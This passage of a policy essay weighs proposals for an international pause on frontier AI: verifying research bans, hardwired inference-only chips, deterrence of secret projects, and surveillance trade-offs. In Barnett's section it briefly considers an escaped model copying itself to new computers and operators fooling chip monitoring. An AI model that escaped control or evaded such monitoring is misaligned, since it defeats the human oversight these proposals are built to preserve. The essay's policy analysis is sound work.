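The restrictions on research are the hardest part of the agreement to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The total computation was around 10^21 operations, which an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could do in about two days. No known method could reliably find every such cluster. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail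 in large models, so researchers who wanted to confirm their results would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce the restrictions, some of which aren't ready to use. They include interviewing researchers, placing auditors in former AI companies, using AI to screen code for banned work, and requiring several employees to sign statements that no such work is under way. Paying whistleblowers may be among the more promising methods. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, an employee who reported illegal AI research could receive at least $100 million if the company paid a $1 billion penalty.

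Thousands or tens of thousands of people probably have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The estimate would be much less relevant once AI systems did most of the research, because a secret project could then copy its AI researchers instead of recruiting people.

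Such restrictions would also face a serious challenge under free speech law in the United States, because the draft covers publishing and teaching banned research as well as doing it. The closest precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979, the government used that law to try to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law was constitutional.

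### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing much of this monitoring with different chips. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley, for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The proposed "hardwired pause" would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years.

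Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These can run a model efficiently but can't practically train one, because they restrict some of the operations that training needs. Some could have the design and weights of one approved model built into them. Such chips already exist, but few companies want a chip tied to a model that will soon be out of date. A pause would remove that drawback. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones. Members of the group add in a Mint article that some training-capable chips might remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves."

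The main advantage over the draft agreement is that inspectors wouldn't have to keep monitoring what the new chips were doing. A data centre full of inference-only chips couldn't switch to frontier training overnight, even if its government left the agreement. Companies could also still earn money from existing models, which should make the pause easier to accept. But a serious flaw discovered later would be difficult to correct in a model whose weights were built into the chip.

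The hardwired pause would still need limits on research to last ten years. If training a model beyond today's frontier takes 200,000 chips and training efficiency triples each year, about 800 old chips would be enough after five years, and three or four after ten. If cutting research effort to a tenth slowed progress in proportion, the same training would still take about 67,000 chips after ten years. The group says that how long the pause could last depends on gains in training efficiency.

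### What could make a pause impossible

Governments that don't want a pause today might want one after a serious accident. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines 15 developments that could make a pause much harder or impossible by then, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Existing chips spread too widely to track, or new production does | Operators find ways to fool the monitoring |
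| Limits on training | Algorithms become much more efficient, or a new approach needs far less training compute | Training works well across small clusters, or research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or lets out one that can survive without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI, or power spreads beyond the United States and China | AI companies gain influence, countries refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules |

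The five developments in the first column all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy but can't reliably take back. Governments could, at great expense, find and move chips that had spread to many countries, but they couldn't make researchers forget a more efficient algorithm. Even shutting down the internet might not stop an escaped model that could copy itself to new computers. The reversible developments are mostly political. For example, a government that refuses inspections today could accept them after an accident.

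The developments can also make each other worse. For example, if more chips go missing, training across small clusters becomes a bigger threat. Inspectors might then have to search smaller sites, and more countries might refuse to let them in.

It may be impossible to recognise the last moment at which a pause would work. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build another model that causes catastrophic harm, even if the first model is harmless itself. No one knows how to measure when a model reaches that point, so a government that waited for proof could act too late. This argument is strong for measures that impose little burden but weaker for an immediate halt, because it would apply at almost any stage of AI development.

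Barnett recommends measures that keep a later pause possible without starting one now. Governments would track AI chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and restrict exports of chipmaking machines. They would also pay for research on monitoring and require companies to report what their models can do. People who think a pause is unnecessary could still support most of these measures, since many also help with ordinary regulation and preventing smuggling.

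### China and secret projects

The most common objection to a pause is that China would take the lead, and it is a good objection to a long pause by the United States alone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in May 2026 US government evaluators placed one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. In July they found another comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while the AI Futures Project estimates about a year.

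Some company leaders have said they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The leaders risk little by saying this while no such agreement exists, but their statements suggest that verification could change what the companies are willing to do.

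An agreement would not have to detect every violation to discourage cheating. If a country would gain G from a secret project that succeeded and lose L if others caught it, and the chance of getting caught is d, then cheating doesn't pay when

d > G / (G + L)

If the gain is three times the loss, the chance of detection has to be above 75%. Four independent methods, each with a 30% chance of finding the project, would together have a 76% chance. In reality the methods would often fail together, for instance if the whole project were inside one military base.

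The size of G depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. Leaders who think it would kill everyone, including them, have nothing to gain by cheating, but almost no punishment would deter leaders who think it would give them control of the world. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want an agreement once they understand the danger. That may be too optimistic, because a government could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still believe that its own scientists could control it.

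As a last resort, the draft lets countries sabotage or bomb a project that they believe is building superintelligence, and asks the others not to retaliate. This threat might deter a small country, but it would be hard to believe against the United States or China, because attacking a data centre in either could start a nuclear war. A country that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable all registered clusters. Nobody could easily force the United States or China to do that, so the agreement would last only as long as both wanted it to.

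### A jump when the pause ends

Critics also worry that a pause would store up progress. Companies would keep buying chips and finding better methods, and once the pause ended they could train a far more powerful model without having learned from any in between. If the number of training-capable chips grows by a factor of h each year and efficiency by a factor of g, then after t years the effective compute available for training has grown by

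(h × g)^t

Suppose chips double and efficiency triples each year. The table shows the jump after a two-year pause, assuming that restrictions cut research effort to a tenth and that progress falls in proportion.

| What governments stop | Growth in effective compute after two years |
|---|---|
| Only large training runs | 36 times |
| Training runs and most research | 5 times |
| Training runs, most research and production of training-capable chips | 1.2 times |

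The objection is therefore strong against a pause that only stops training, such as the one in the 2023 open letter. It is much weaker against the other two proposals, because the draft agreement restricts research and lets the Executive Council limit chip production, and the hardwired pause ends production of training-capable chips. If only the best tenth of researchers carried on and they still made a third of the progress, the last figure in the table would be about 2.

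Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they tripled the training limit every six months, developers would need four steps, or two years, to use a 36-fold increase, and testers could examine the models at each step. Companies would press hard for a faster schedule because they would already own the chips.

### Who would control the monitoring

A system that can stop anyone from training a powerful model gives its operators a great deal of power. The United States and China could together decide what every other country may build, and their inspectors could question scientists and read private code. A government could also use the list of AI researchers to watch its critics.

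Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. This argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon, since anyone else would be weighing new surveillance powers against a danger that may never arrive. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite, such as existing US surveillance programmes, show that governments can do this kind of monitoring but give little reassurance about abuse.

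The hardwired pause would probably need less surveillance of individuals, because most of its controls would apply to factories. But someone would have to choose the approved models, and for ten years that choice could favour particular companies or political views. Either system would be safer if independent courts could review its decisions and inspectors collected only the information they needed to check compliance.

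### The cost of delay

A pause would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. For example, people might die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure. Suppose a ten-year pause delayed advances that would have saved a million lives a year. Ten million people would die as a result, or about one in 800 of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the pause would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. If the advances would have saved 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths, the pause would have to lower the chance by more than 2.5 points.

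Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and say that many experts estimate the risk at about that level. If that were right and a pause halved the risk, the pause would be worthwhile even at the higher estimate of its cost. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts might put the risk at one in 10,000. At that level, a pause could not save enough lives to justify even the lower cost. Most of the disagreement over a pause comes from these risk estimates, which nobody can test.

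A pause would sacrifice fewer benefits if people could keep using existing models and developing specialised medical AI, as the draft agreement allows. But a long pause could discourage investment in those uses too, and the delayed models might have made the world safer, for example by finding software flaws before criminals did.

### First steps between Washington and Beijing

By the time Nautilus described the hardwired pause, the American and Chinese governments had both refused to slow AI through regulation. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest building up to an agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. This would extend their 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Next they would set up secure lines between senior officials, confidentially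 tell each other about their most dangerous systems every year, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking them only after these steps.

These early promises would be almost impossible to verify, but they would give officials practice in working together and might prevent a misunderstanding during an accident. Going further has some precedent. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Missiles are easier to count than copies of software, so the two governments could begin by inspecting one commercial data centre in each country. This trial would not limit either side's development, and it would show whether inspectors can tell training from ordinary use before anyone's security depends on it.
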